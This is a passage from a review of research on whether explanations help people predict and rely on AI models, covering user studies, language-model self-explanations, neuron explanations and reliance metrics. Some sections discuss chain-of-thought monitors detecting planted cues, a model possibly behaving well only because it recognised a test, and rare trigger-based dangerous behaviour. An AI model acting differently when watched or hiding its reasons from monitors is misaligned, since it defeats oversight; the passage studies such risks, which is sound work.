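To predict the decision for the applicant with four years, a reader of the counterfactual has to assume that if three years are enough, four are too. That holds for the loan model, whose score never falls as years in job rise. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that such inferences can fail for complex models. In its example, a bank refuses a borrower and advises her to raise her account balance to $14,000. If the model is not monotonic, a balance above that figure could get her refused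 again. If the result is not stable, a small difference in some other factor could also get her refused.

The applicant who earns 42,000 euros meets none of the conditions in Ana's three counterfactuals: an income of 45,000 euros, three years in the job, or a debt ratio of 35%. Someone who knew only the counterfactuals would probably predict a refusal. The attributions are more useful for this applicant because they give a rate for each factor, so the reader can add 48 points for the partial improvement in income and 22 for the one in debt. The resulting forecast is ten points too high, but it predicts the right decision.

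Whoever picks the test applicants can therefore make either explanation look better. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar effect with language models. The apparent benefit of explanations depended strongly on how the researchers had altered the questions.

### Measuring the gain

People can often predict a model fairly well with no explanation at all. Hase and Bansal's volunteers started at about 71% accuracy on tables of facts and 63% on text, when guessing would have given 50%. The figure of interest is therefore the gain:

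$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without explanations}$$

Accuracy with explanations and accuracy without them must both come from inputs whose outputs people have not already seen. If loan officers predict 14 of 20 new decisions correctly without explanations and 16 with them, the gain is 10 percentage points. Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy with explanations by the accuracy without them instead of subtracting. The same gain then produces a larger ratio when people start lower. Going from 50% to 60% gives 1.2, while going from 80% to 90% gives about 1.13.

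Hase and Bansal's forward test shows how researchers obtain the two figures. Volunteers first studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Afterward, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

An explanation can inflate the gain by revealing the model's output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal, people predict the model's output for an input after seeing an explanation for that same input. Hase and Bansal point out that this often makes the task trivial. A LIME explanation, for instance, includes the model's predicted probability. Anyone who sees that Ana's attributions add up to −150, and knows that the typical applicant scores 420, can predict her refusal by subtraction. Colin and colleagues imagine an attribution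 method that encodes only the model's output. People using it would predict perfectly without learning anything about how the model works.

There are two ways to prevent this. Hase and Bansal explain some inputs and test people on others, and in their counterfactual test they explain the original input and ask about the altered one. Colin and colleagues withhold explanations during the test, so that people have to apply what they learned earlier. *VisionLogic* (2025) does the same for images, with a control group that never sees an explanation. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) does not take this precaution. Its participants first classified texts unaided, then predicted the model's output while looking at an explanation that showed how much each concept contributed to one class or the other, so a high score may only mean that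 the display was easy to read.

Researchers also have to rule out several other reasons for a good score:

- If the model is usually right, people can do well by answering the question themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of inputs that the model classified correctly and incorrectly.
- If people may skip inputs, a method that helps with only a few easy cases looks better than it is. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time.
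- People improve with practice. Colin and colleagues object to designs in which the same people are tested first without explanations and then with them, and they gave each participant only one condition. Hase and Bansal's design has this weakness, since their volunteers had studied the examples twice by the second round.
- Any picture next to the input might make people look more carefully. Colin and colleagues gave one group a sham explanation, a heat map of the visually striking parts of the image that had nothing to do with the model.

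A test can miss a real improvement in people's ability to predict a model if they forget what they learned. Some of Hase and Bansal's volunteers found it hard to remember what they had learned because they could not look back at the examples. Colin and colleagues instead let people consult a set of examples during the test.

### Gains from explaining single outputs

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five types of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule under which the output would very probably stay the same; a prototype method, which shows a similar known case; a decision-boundary method, which edits the input step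 by step until the output changes; and a combination of all four.

The 2,166 responses showed two clear gains in accuracy. LIME raised accuracy on the personal records by 11.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), with forward and counterfactual tests pooled. The prototype method raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 18), with text and records pooled. In forward tests alone, no method produced a clear gain, and three of the five estimates were slightly negative. The combined explanations did not clearly help either.

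Even the two positive results are weak evidence. Hase and Bansal report twenty such comparisons, and about one would look significant at the 5% level by chance if no method worked. They also acknowledge that the intervals are wide and the study may have been too small to detect some gains. LIME's slopes would mislead the officer about Ben, but his case may not be typical, because LIME was the method that helped most on real tables of personal facts.

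One of their failures resembles the applicant with 42,000 euros. The model rated a review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. The altered review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", along with other changes, and the model rated it negative. The rule didn't cover reviews without "bittersweet", so people couldn't use it to predict the new rating. After people had seen explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 answers for this item were right, and no method improved on the earlier round.

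Colin and colleagues tested how well people could predict image classifiers, with about 240 online participants for each of three tasks. In the first task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it classified leaves from two plant families that lay people cannot tell apart by shape. In the third, the model often confused two species of fox, and it had misclassified half of the images that participants saw. Participants went through three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. The explanations were heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that a method rates as important for the output. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round for the two control groups and three of the six explanation methods.

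| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Sham | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Saliency | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three rounds, three methods clearly beat no explanation on the huskies and three did on the leaves, but only SmoothGrad did on both. No method helped on the foxes. Colin and colleagues conclude from the sham group that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but on the leaves that group did slightly better than the group without explanations.

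They suggest that heat maps show which part of an image the model uses, but not which property of that part matters. If the map highlights the snow behind a wolf, the viewer has learned the rule, but if it highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responds to their shape, their size or something else. Consistent with this, the methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This pattern comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, so the explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test.

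### Showing people the whole model

The officer could have predicted Ben's result exactly from the loan formula. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 online participants, on how much it helps to show people a complete formula. The model estimated the prices of New York City apartments. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For some, the model used all eight, and for others it used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some saw the formula, with figures such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the output. The researchers designed the models to give the same rounded estimates for almost every apartment, so that only the presentation differed.

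The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others guessed the model's price estimate for each apartment, saw the actual estimate, and then gave their own. People who saw the two-factor formula predicted the model best, as the researchers had expected. People who saw the eight-factor formula predicted it worst, behind even those who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave the same results. Seeing the formula therefore helped only when it was short, although the finding about the longer formula comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned.

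The experiments also tested whether people noticed when the model was badly wrong. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's estimate was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms. In both experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups stayed about equally close to the model's estimate.

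One suggested explanation was that predicting the model accurately drew people towards its mistakes. People who couldn't see the formula often underestimated the model's predictions for the odd apartments, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the strange layout. Their low guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate, and may have kept that estimate down. The other suggested explanation was that all the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

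In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected it. In the fourth, none of the 800 people had to predict the model, but those who saw the formula again corrected it less, so people's earlier guesses about the model can't fully explain the effect. When a message pointed out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, which fits the idea that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. People who can predict a model may still miss its errors, so researchers need separate tests of whether people follow it at the right times.

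### How faithful an explanation has to be

Colin and colleagues also compared their results with a common measure of faithfulness, an erasure test on pixels. The methods that scored best on it were not the ones that helped people most, and the correlation may even have been slightly negative. But the methods also produced pictures that looked very different, and a faithful heat map can be too cluttered to use.

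In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the look of the heat maps constant and varied only their accuracy. They generated wavy curves in which one peak or valley, hidden among random bumps of similar size, determined the class. They used no trained model, so they knew the true explanation exactly. Participants saw each curve with a highlighted stretch and predicted whether the supposed AI would assign it to class A or class B. In four groups, the highlighting overlapped with the decisive stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants could see the highlighting during the test, but it did not give away the answer because they still had to see whether it marked a peak or a valley.

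Two hundred people took part, in a study whose hypotheses and analyses the researchers had registered in advance. After 20 practice curves with feedback, they predicted 20 more without it:

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

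Faithfulness did affect accuracy here, which was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues interpret the lack of any further fall below 70% overlap as a sign of a threshold. It could also be that accuracy had little room left to fall, since guessing gives 50% accuracy and the 70% overlap group was already close to that. Colin and colleagues' result is compatible with this one if real methods differ little in faithfulness or if clutter outweighs those differences.

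Even with perfect explanations (100% overlap), participants tended to fall into two clusters, one highly accurate and one close to guessing, and Baer and colleagues could not say why. Some people also predicted well but described the wrong rule afterwards, so predicting a model accurately does not guarantee being able to explain it. The study had no group without explanations, so it measured the effect of making an explanation worse but not the benefit of having one.

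People's ratings of the explanations were a poor substitute for testing their predictions, because the ratings correlated with accurate prediction only in the group with 100% overlap. Hase and Bansal had likewise found no evidence that people predicted better from explanations they rated more highly.

### Reading, remembering and reversing an explanation

In most of these experiments, people either had the explanation in front of them or had to remember it. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested 340 people in both situations. Neural networks used six attributes to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they were edible. Participants received a simplified description of the whole network as weights to multiply by the attributes and add up, as a tree of if-then rules, or as a mixture of the two.

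People given rules predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs correctly while they could see the rules, and 63.9% when they could not. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. People given weights did about equally well either way. Bin Rawshan and colleagues infer that weights are easier to absorb and that rules are easier to read than to recall. The claim about rules is well supported, but the claim about weights is less certain. Everyone had seen an explanation at some point, so the similar scores could also mean that the weights hardly helped in either situation. This is more plausible for the mushrooms, where people who could see the weights got only 65.6% right.

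When people could see the explanation, rules were better than weights for mushrooms, whose attributes combine in less additive ways. Weights were better for wine when people had to rely on memory. The loan model has both, since most of it is a weighted sum but the 50-point penalty is a rule. The results exclude another 300 people who failed an initial check of whether they understood the display.

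Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used the harder counterfactual task, in which people had to change one attribute to flip the network's output. For wine, people with weights managed this 43.6% of the time and people with rules 26.8%. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), which tested how well people understood a system that recommends items to groups, also found that counterfactual questions were difficult. People took nearly two minutes on average to answer each one, about twice as long as for forward questions, with or without an explanation. One likely reason is that they had to run through the model in their heads several times for each one.

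This is a reason to expect counterfactual explanations to help, since they do part of that work for the reader, as Ana's did for Ben's case. But the evidence is mixed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance scores, counterfactuals with a single value, counterfactuals with a range of values, and no explanation. It did not confirm the benefits that earlier work had reported for single-value counterfactuals. Its participants estimated true values, not the model's outputs, so it tests prediction of the model only indirectly.

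Studies with people are slow and hard to run on a large scale, so some researchers now use language models as the test subjects. *ConSim* (2025) gives a language model the same task as a human participant. The language model reads a description of the task and examples of the outputs of the model being explained, then predicts that model's outputs on new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can make these predictions without using the explanation. If it already knows how to classify film reviews, for example, it may rely on that knowledge to predict another model's outputs, and its score would then be weak evidence of whether the explanation would help a person.

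## Predicting language models, and whether prediction is the right goal

The loan model makes one of two decisions, so random guesses about it are right half the time. A language model can produce more texts than anyone could list. Suppose the lender uses one to draft Ana's refusal letter. A loan officer who knows the language model well may expect the letter to mention her debt ratio, but will almost never predict the exact words.

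### Scoring predictions of free text

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use summaries to illustrate the problem. A model may accurately explain that names matter in a summary, but a reader who then writes a summary full of names may still not match the model's own. They suggested showing people the model's real output among fakes and asking them to pick it out. The fakes would have to leave out the names, or people could not use the explanation to choose.

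Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored content instead of wording in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They split each explanation into small pieces, such as "include the key event", and counted how many appeared in the model's output for a new input. If an explanation of the lender's letters leads the officer to expect the next letter to mention both the debt ratio and the time in the job, but that letter mentions only the debt ratio, the score is 50%.

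For OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, annotators found 81% to 89% of the expected content in news summaries, but only 51% to 59% in answers to medical questions. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that medical advice is harder to predict because a small change in the question can change the advice completely. For example, someone with chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly, but if they mention a high-caffeine supplement, they might be told to stop taking it. The score for summaries probably overstates how much the explanations help, since most news summaries include the key event anyway, and the study did not measure how well people would have predicted without an explanation. The medical score is also less reliable, because GPT-4 Turbo made mistakes when splitting 13 of 30 medical explanations.

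Randomness also makes prediction harder, even for yes/no questions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a single run is not decisive evidence about an explanation. If a model answers "yes" in 80% of runs, nobody can expect to predict more than 80% of its answers to that question correctly.

### Comparing an explanation with the model's other answers

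Chen and colleagues limited their experiments to tasks with two possible answers. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 also considers pork belly hard to find there, but when asked, GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

To test this systematically, they had language models write six or ten related questions for each explanation. Readers decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question, and the researchers discarded questions for which it implied none. They then compared the readers' answers with the model's:

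$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x') = o(x')\bigr]$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between two questions in } C^*$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ is the answer a reader infers for question $x'$, and $o(x')$ is the model's actual answer. The bracket is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. If readers can infer answers to six of ten questions and five of those answers match the model's, precision is 5/6, or 83%. Generality is higher when the six questions differ more from one another. "Humans do not consume meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions.

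The table shows precision, in percent, for explanations that the models wrote before answering (chain of thought) and after answering (post hoc).

| Task | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual yes/no questions | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Choosing the reply people preferred | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's. Chen and colleagues had expected explanations to be more precise when the model wrote them before its answer, since the answer could then depend on the explanation, but the order made no clear difference. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02, where 1 would be perfect correlation). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings cannot fully explain why the correlation with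 precision was so weak. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the models easier to predict.

These scores are for models from 2023. Chen and colleagues did not test how well readers could predict the same answers without the explanations, so the scores do not measure how much the explanations helped.

### What later studies found

Later researchers added that comparison. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, a predictor forecasts the model's answer to a new question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

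Hong and Roth used this design with 28 people who predicted GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation. Explanations that raise confidence this much and accuracy so little could make people less likely to check the model.

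Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found larger gains when language models made the predictions. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, mostly on records of people, such as patients who might have heart disease. Each model classified a person and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would classify someone whose record differed in one or two facts. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

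$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The loan officers who improved from 14 to 16 correct predictions out of 20 had a normalised gain of 0.10/0.30, or one third. The 18 models' explanations produced normalised gains of 11% to 37%, which corresponded to 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

The explanations helped on average, but between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The normalised gain was only 6% on such dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes records.

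Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always picked the model's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 78%, while the explanations achieved 36%.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanation contains information that an outsider lacks. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations achieved a normalised gain 2 to 4 percentage points higher, which Mayne and colleagues attribute to privileged self-knowledge. But the substitutes still achieved gains of 28% to 33%, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply, perhaps just a sensible reason for the answer.

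Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of privileged self-knowledge in a different test. They trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, then trained other models on the same data to predict the first models' behaviour. Both groups predicted equally well. This does not directly contradict the result from Mayne and colleagues, who compared written explanations from models without this training.

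The training data came from unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Training on many such experiments made models better at predicting the effects of changes to their prompts, including prompts from a source not used in training. Training them to write explanations worked less reliably. On new cases, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

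Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model when its written reasoning helped another model predict its answers. In one test, they added cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a cue had changed the answer. Training improved the monitor's score by 35 points, on a measure that penalises both missed cues and false alarms, but the improvement did not extend to cues that argued against an answer. On more varied related questions, prediction improved by only 2 points. Success with planted cues is therefore weak evidence that people could predict the model more generally.

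### Using another model as the predictor

Most of these studies used language models as predictors, and Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could replace human readers. On the factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other (0.49 versus 0.50, on a scale that corrects for chance). On preferred replies, its agreement with people was slightly higher than theirs with each other, but both figures were low, at about 0.3.

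Hong and Roth's results are less encouraging. Their model judge made the same yes/no prediction as people only about 60% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy by about 15 points on average for a stronger model judge, about 31 for a weaker one and 2 for people. These gains are not strictly comparable, because the model judges also had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all, and they saw explanations from more models. Even so, the difference is a reason not to use a language model's gain to estimate a person's.

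The appropriate predictor depends on who will use the explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) allows the predictor to be a user or a piece of code. Hase and Potts note that developers already use language models to read other models' reasoning and look for safety problems. A test with a model as the predictor suits that purpose, because a model is the intended reader. Such a test can't show whether Ana would understand a letter from the bank. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a network's raw weights, the numbers that define it. The weights are a perfectly faithful explanation, and a computer could reproduce the network's outputs from them, but hardly anyone could use them to predict anything.

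### Predicting what happens inside a model

Researchers have also used prediction to score explanations of a network's parts. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) studied neurons, the simple units of a network, in GPT-2, an older language model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* summarises their method. GPT-4 first sees texts along with a neuron's activity and writes a short explanation of when the neuron is active. It then uses the explanation to simulate the neuron's activity. Finally, the researchers score the explanation by comparing the simulated activity with the real activity.

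OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, meaning they accounted for most of what strongly activated the neuron. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people.

Even a high score would not show what function the neuron serves. A neuron that is active at full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. "Active at full stops" predicts the neuron's activity equally well in both cases. OpenAI also warned that explanations with high scores might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they describe only a correlation.

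Later methods describe larger patterns of activity. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity down into features, which language models can label. Natural-language autoencoders describe the activity in ordinary prose, and activation oracles answer questions about it. Karvonen and colleagues asked three leading models to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would alter a target model's behaviour, giving them access to each of these tools in turn. None of the three predicted better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone.

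The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. A model judge found that the natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour. Similar tools had helped in earlier audits of models deliberately trained to behave oddly. In those models, the unusual behaviour often appeared in the internal activity as a concept absent from the prompt, which made it easier to notice.

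### The case for prediction

The main argument for making prediction the goal is that anyone with access to the model can check a prediction against its output. Karvonen and colleagues point out that explanations usually can't be checked directly, because the true causes of a model's behaviour are unknown. Mayne and colleagues add that prediction tests should remain informative as models improve. Tests that look for reasoning errors or susceptibility to planted cues become less useful as models stop making those mistakes.

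Prediction is also useful in practice, because an auditor can ask about the inputs that matter for a particular use. *Self-CTRL* describes a hypothetical model that accurately explains that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". The rule is poor, but an auditor who knows it could predict that the model will refuse a question about bath bombs and answer a dangerous request that avoids the word. Chen and colleagues think that users and developers should choose the test questions that matter to them, because no single set suits every application.

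### Prediction without understanding

One objection is that a second black box could make the predictions. The lender could train another network to copy the loan model's decisions, and that network might predict every applicant's result without anyone discovering the 50-point penalty. Running the original model would be even simpler. Karvonen and colleagues concede this about their own test, since anyone who can run the model can change the prompt and see what happens.

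They defend the test as practice for cases that nobody can check this way. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, even though it never wrote this down. There may be no clean change to the prompt that would settle the question. A method that fails on cases researchers can check deserves less trust on the others. Success would be weaker evidence, because the harder cases may differ from those in the test.

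The objection refutes the view that accurate prediction by any system amounts to human understanding. It is weaker against a test in which a person predicts the model's behaviour without running it, and the explanation is credited only with how much it improves the person's predictions. That person may still have memorised a rule without knowing why it works, but they can use it to anticipate what the model will do.

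People can also understand a mechanism without being able to compute its output. Most people who know how long multiplication works couldn't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar case from earlier research on rhyming couplets. By the end of the first line, a language model already represented a candidate word for the end of the second. Someone can understand this without knowing which word the model will produce.

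Such knowledge does support other predictions. If the model is planning its rhyme, replacing the candidate word inside the network should change how the second line ends. A test in which people only predict the next line would not measure whether they can predict this change, so a low score does not prove that a person has learned nothing about the mechanism. A developer who wants to alter the mechanism may care more about the effect of replacing the word than about predicting the couplet. Ana can't change anything inside the lender's model, so predicting its decisions is much closer to what she needs.

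### One exception in 10,000

A more serious problem for prediction as a goal is that average scores hide rare behaviour. Suppose a model follows a simple rule on 9,999 of every 10,000 inputs and does the opposite on the remaining one. One person knows only the rule, and another also knows when the model departs from it. Their expected scores depend on the test:

| Test inputs | Knows only the rule | Also knows the exception |
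|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 99.99% | 100% |
| Half ordinary inputs, half exceptions | 50% | 100% |
| Only exceptions | 0% | 100% |

On random inputs, learning about the exception adds only 0.01 percentage points to prediction accuracy. Whether the exception matters depends on what the model does in those cases. If it misspells a name, the first person may know enough. If it gives dangerous instructions, a model that handles a million requests a day will give them about 100 times a day. An attacker who discovers what triggers the exception can make it happen every time.

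A random test will often miss the exception. The probability that 1,000 random inputs contain no exceptions is 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 90%, and it takes about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including one. Normalising the gain doesn't solve this, because even though the second person achieves the full possible improvement, the whole result may depend on a single answer in a test with 10,000 inputs.

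The choice of inputs therefore determines what the test can show. Mayne and colleagues selected similar records from real datasets and balanced the correct labels, so their scores describe performance on that mixture. They acknowledge that such an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. For their more varied questions, Hase and Potts deliberately kept cases in which the two models disagreed about the correct answer, which made the model's behaviour harder to predict.

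Prediction can still be a goal, since a person who knows the exception passes every version of the test. But a score is of little use without a description of the inputs, and a developer who chooses only ordinary inputs can make a dangerous model look well understood. An auditor should include cases where a wrong prediction would be harmful, even if they are rare in normal use.

Finding those cases is difficult when nobody knows what triggers them. Karvonen and colleagues search for them by running a model on tens of thousands of prompts, having a second model flag surprising responses, and changing the prompts to find out what caused those responses. An investigation costs about one or two dollars. But the search misses any behaviour that doesn't appear in the sampled responses or that the second model doesn't flag. Even 10,000 random prompts would have a 37% chance of missing the exception.

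## Testing whether an explanation helps users rely on a model correctly

A person can predict exactly what a model will recommend and still not know whether the recommendation is right. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its most obvious mistake. A loan officer has to decide for each applicant whether to follow a model's advice, and an explanation is useful to the officer only if it improves those decisions.

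### Why more trust is not the goal

Trusting an unreliable system does harm, yet researchers often justify explanations on the grounds that they make people trust AI. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little trust also does harm. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

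Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An officer may trust the model but be too busy to consult it, or distrust it but follow it because nothing better is available. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's answers to a questionnaire about trusting an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Measuring reliance therefore requires observing people's decisions.

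Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also describe resolution, which is how precisely a person adjusts their trust to different levels of capability. Suppose a credit model is correct for 90% of employees and 70% of self-employed applicants, and a loan officer sees equal numbers of both. An officer who expects the model to be correct 80% of the time for everyone is right on average, but trusts it too much for self-employed applicants and too little for employees. Raising the officer's trust equally for both groups would fix the undertrust for employees but worsen the overtrust for self-employed applicants.

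*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) describes trust in a model as the belief that it will keep a particular contract, held by someone who stands to lose something if it doesn't. A lender might trust a model to predict repayment, or to treat men and women alike. Evidence that the model predicts repayment is no reason to trust it to treat men and women alike, so Jacovi and his colleagues want researchers to state which contract they mean.

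They call trust warranted when the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. A rich company may produce both a good model and an attractive interface, so the two often go together. But trust based on the interface would remain if the model's accuracy collapsed, so it is unwarranted even when the model is good.

This definition suggests testing explanations by measuring how much people trust a model before and after it is made better or worse. If a lender replaced its model with a coin toss, and loan officers who saw the same style of explanation trusted the coin toss as much as they had trusted the model, the explanations would have been producing unwarranted trust. An explanation also succeeds if it makes people distrust a bad model.

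Warranted trust can come from a model's good record on tests that resemble real use, or from seeing that its reasoning is sensible. In the second case, users must already have some idea of what sensible reasoning looks like. A lay person can follow every step of a small decision tree for a medical diagnosis without knowing whether the steps are sound.

### Counting the cases in which users should follow the model

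Suppose users decide 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from a model that is right on 80 of them. The table compares their decisions without an explanation, with one that is merely persuasive, and with one that helps them recognise the model's mistakes.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 76 | 80 | 74 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 16 | 20 | 8 |
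| Agreement with the model | 92% | 100% | 82% |
| Correct final decisions | 80% | 80% | 86% |

Without an explanation, users correctly follow the model in 76 cases and correctly override it in 4, so their accuracy is 80%. With the persuasive explanation, they stop making both their four mistaken overrides and their four justified ones, so their accuracy stays the same. A company that measured success by users' agreement with the model would choose this explanation and rank the informative one last.

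With the informative explanation, users override two more right answers than they did without it, but they follow eight fewer wrong ones. The explanation is worth using unless overriding a right answer does more than four times as much harm as following a wrong one.

These counts do not show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, since a user who follows a right answer may have reached it alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer each question, see the advice, and answer again. They set aside the cases in which the first answer already matched the advice. Over-reliance then means giving up a right answer for the model's wrong one, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer when the model's is right. (Other researchers use "over-reliance" more loosely, for any agreement with wrong advice.) Schemmer and colleagues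 measure how often people avoid each error:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the user switches to the model's right answer}}{\text{cases in which the user starts wrong and the model is right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the user keeps a right answer}}{\text{cases in which the user starts right and the model is wrong}}$$

To apply these to the 100 cases, suppose users working alone would get 75 right: 60 of the 80 that the model gets right and 15 of the 20 that it gets wrong. They would then start out disagreeing with the model in 35 cases. Suppose also they never change an answer that matches the model's. The last row gives the switch fraction, which is the share of those 35 disagreements in which the user switches to the model's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses this measure.

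| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 16 of 20 (80%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 4 of 15 (27%) | 0 of 15 (0%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Switch fraction | 27 of 35 (77%) | 35 of 35 (100%) | 17 of 35 (49%) |

Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the model together do better than either would alone. The informative explanation meets this standard, because users score 86% with it, compared with 75% for users alone and 80% for the model alone. Without an explanation, the model's advice raises users' score from 75% to 80%, but the lender could get the same 80% by letting the model decide.

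Sometimes no explanation can meet the standard. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the model's mistakes follow no pattern a person could recognise, the best policy is to go with whichever is right more often, the person or the model.

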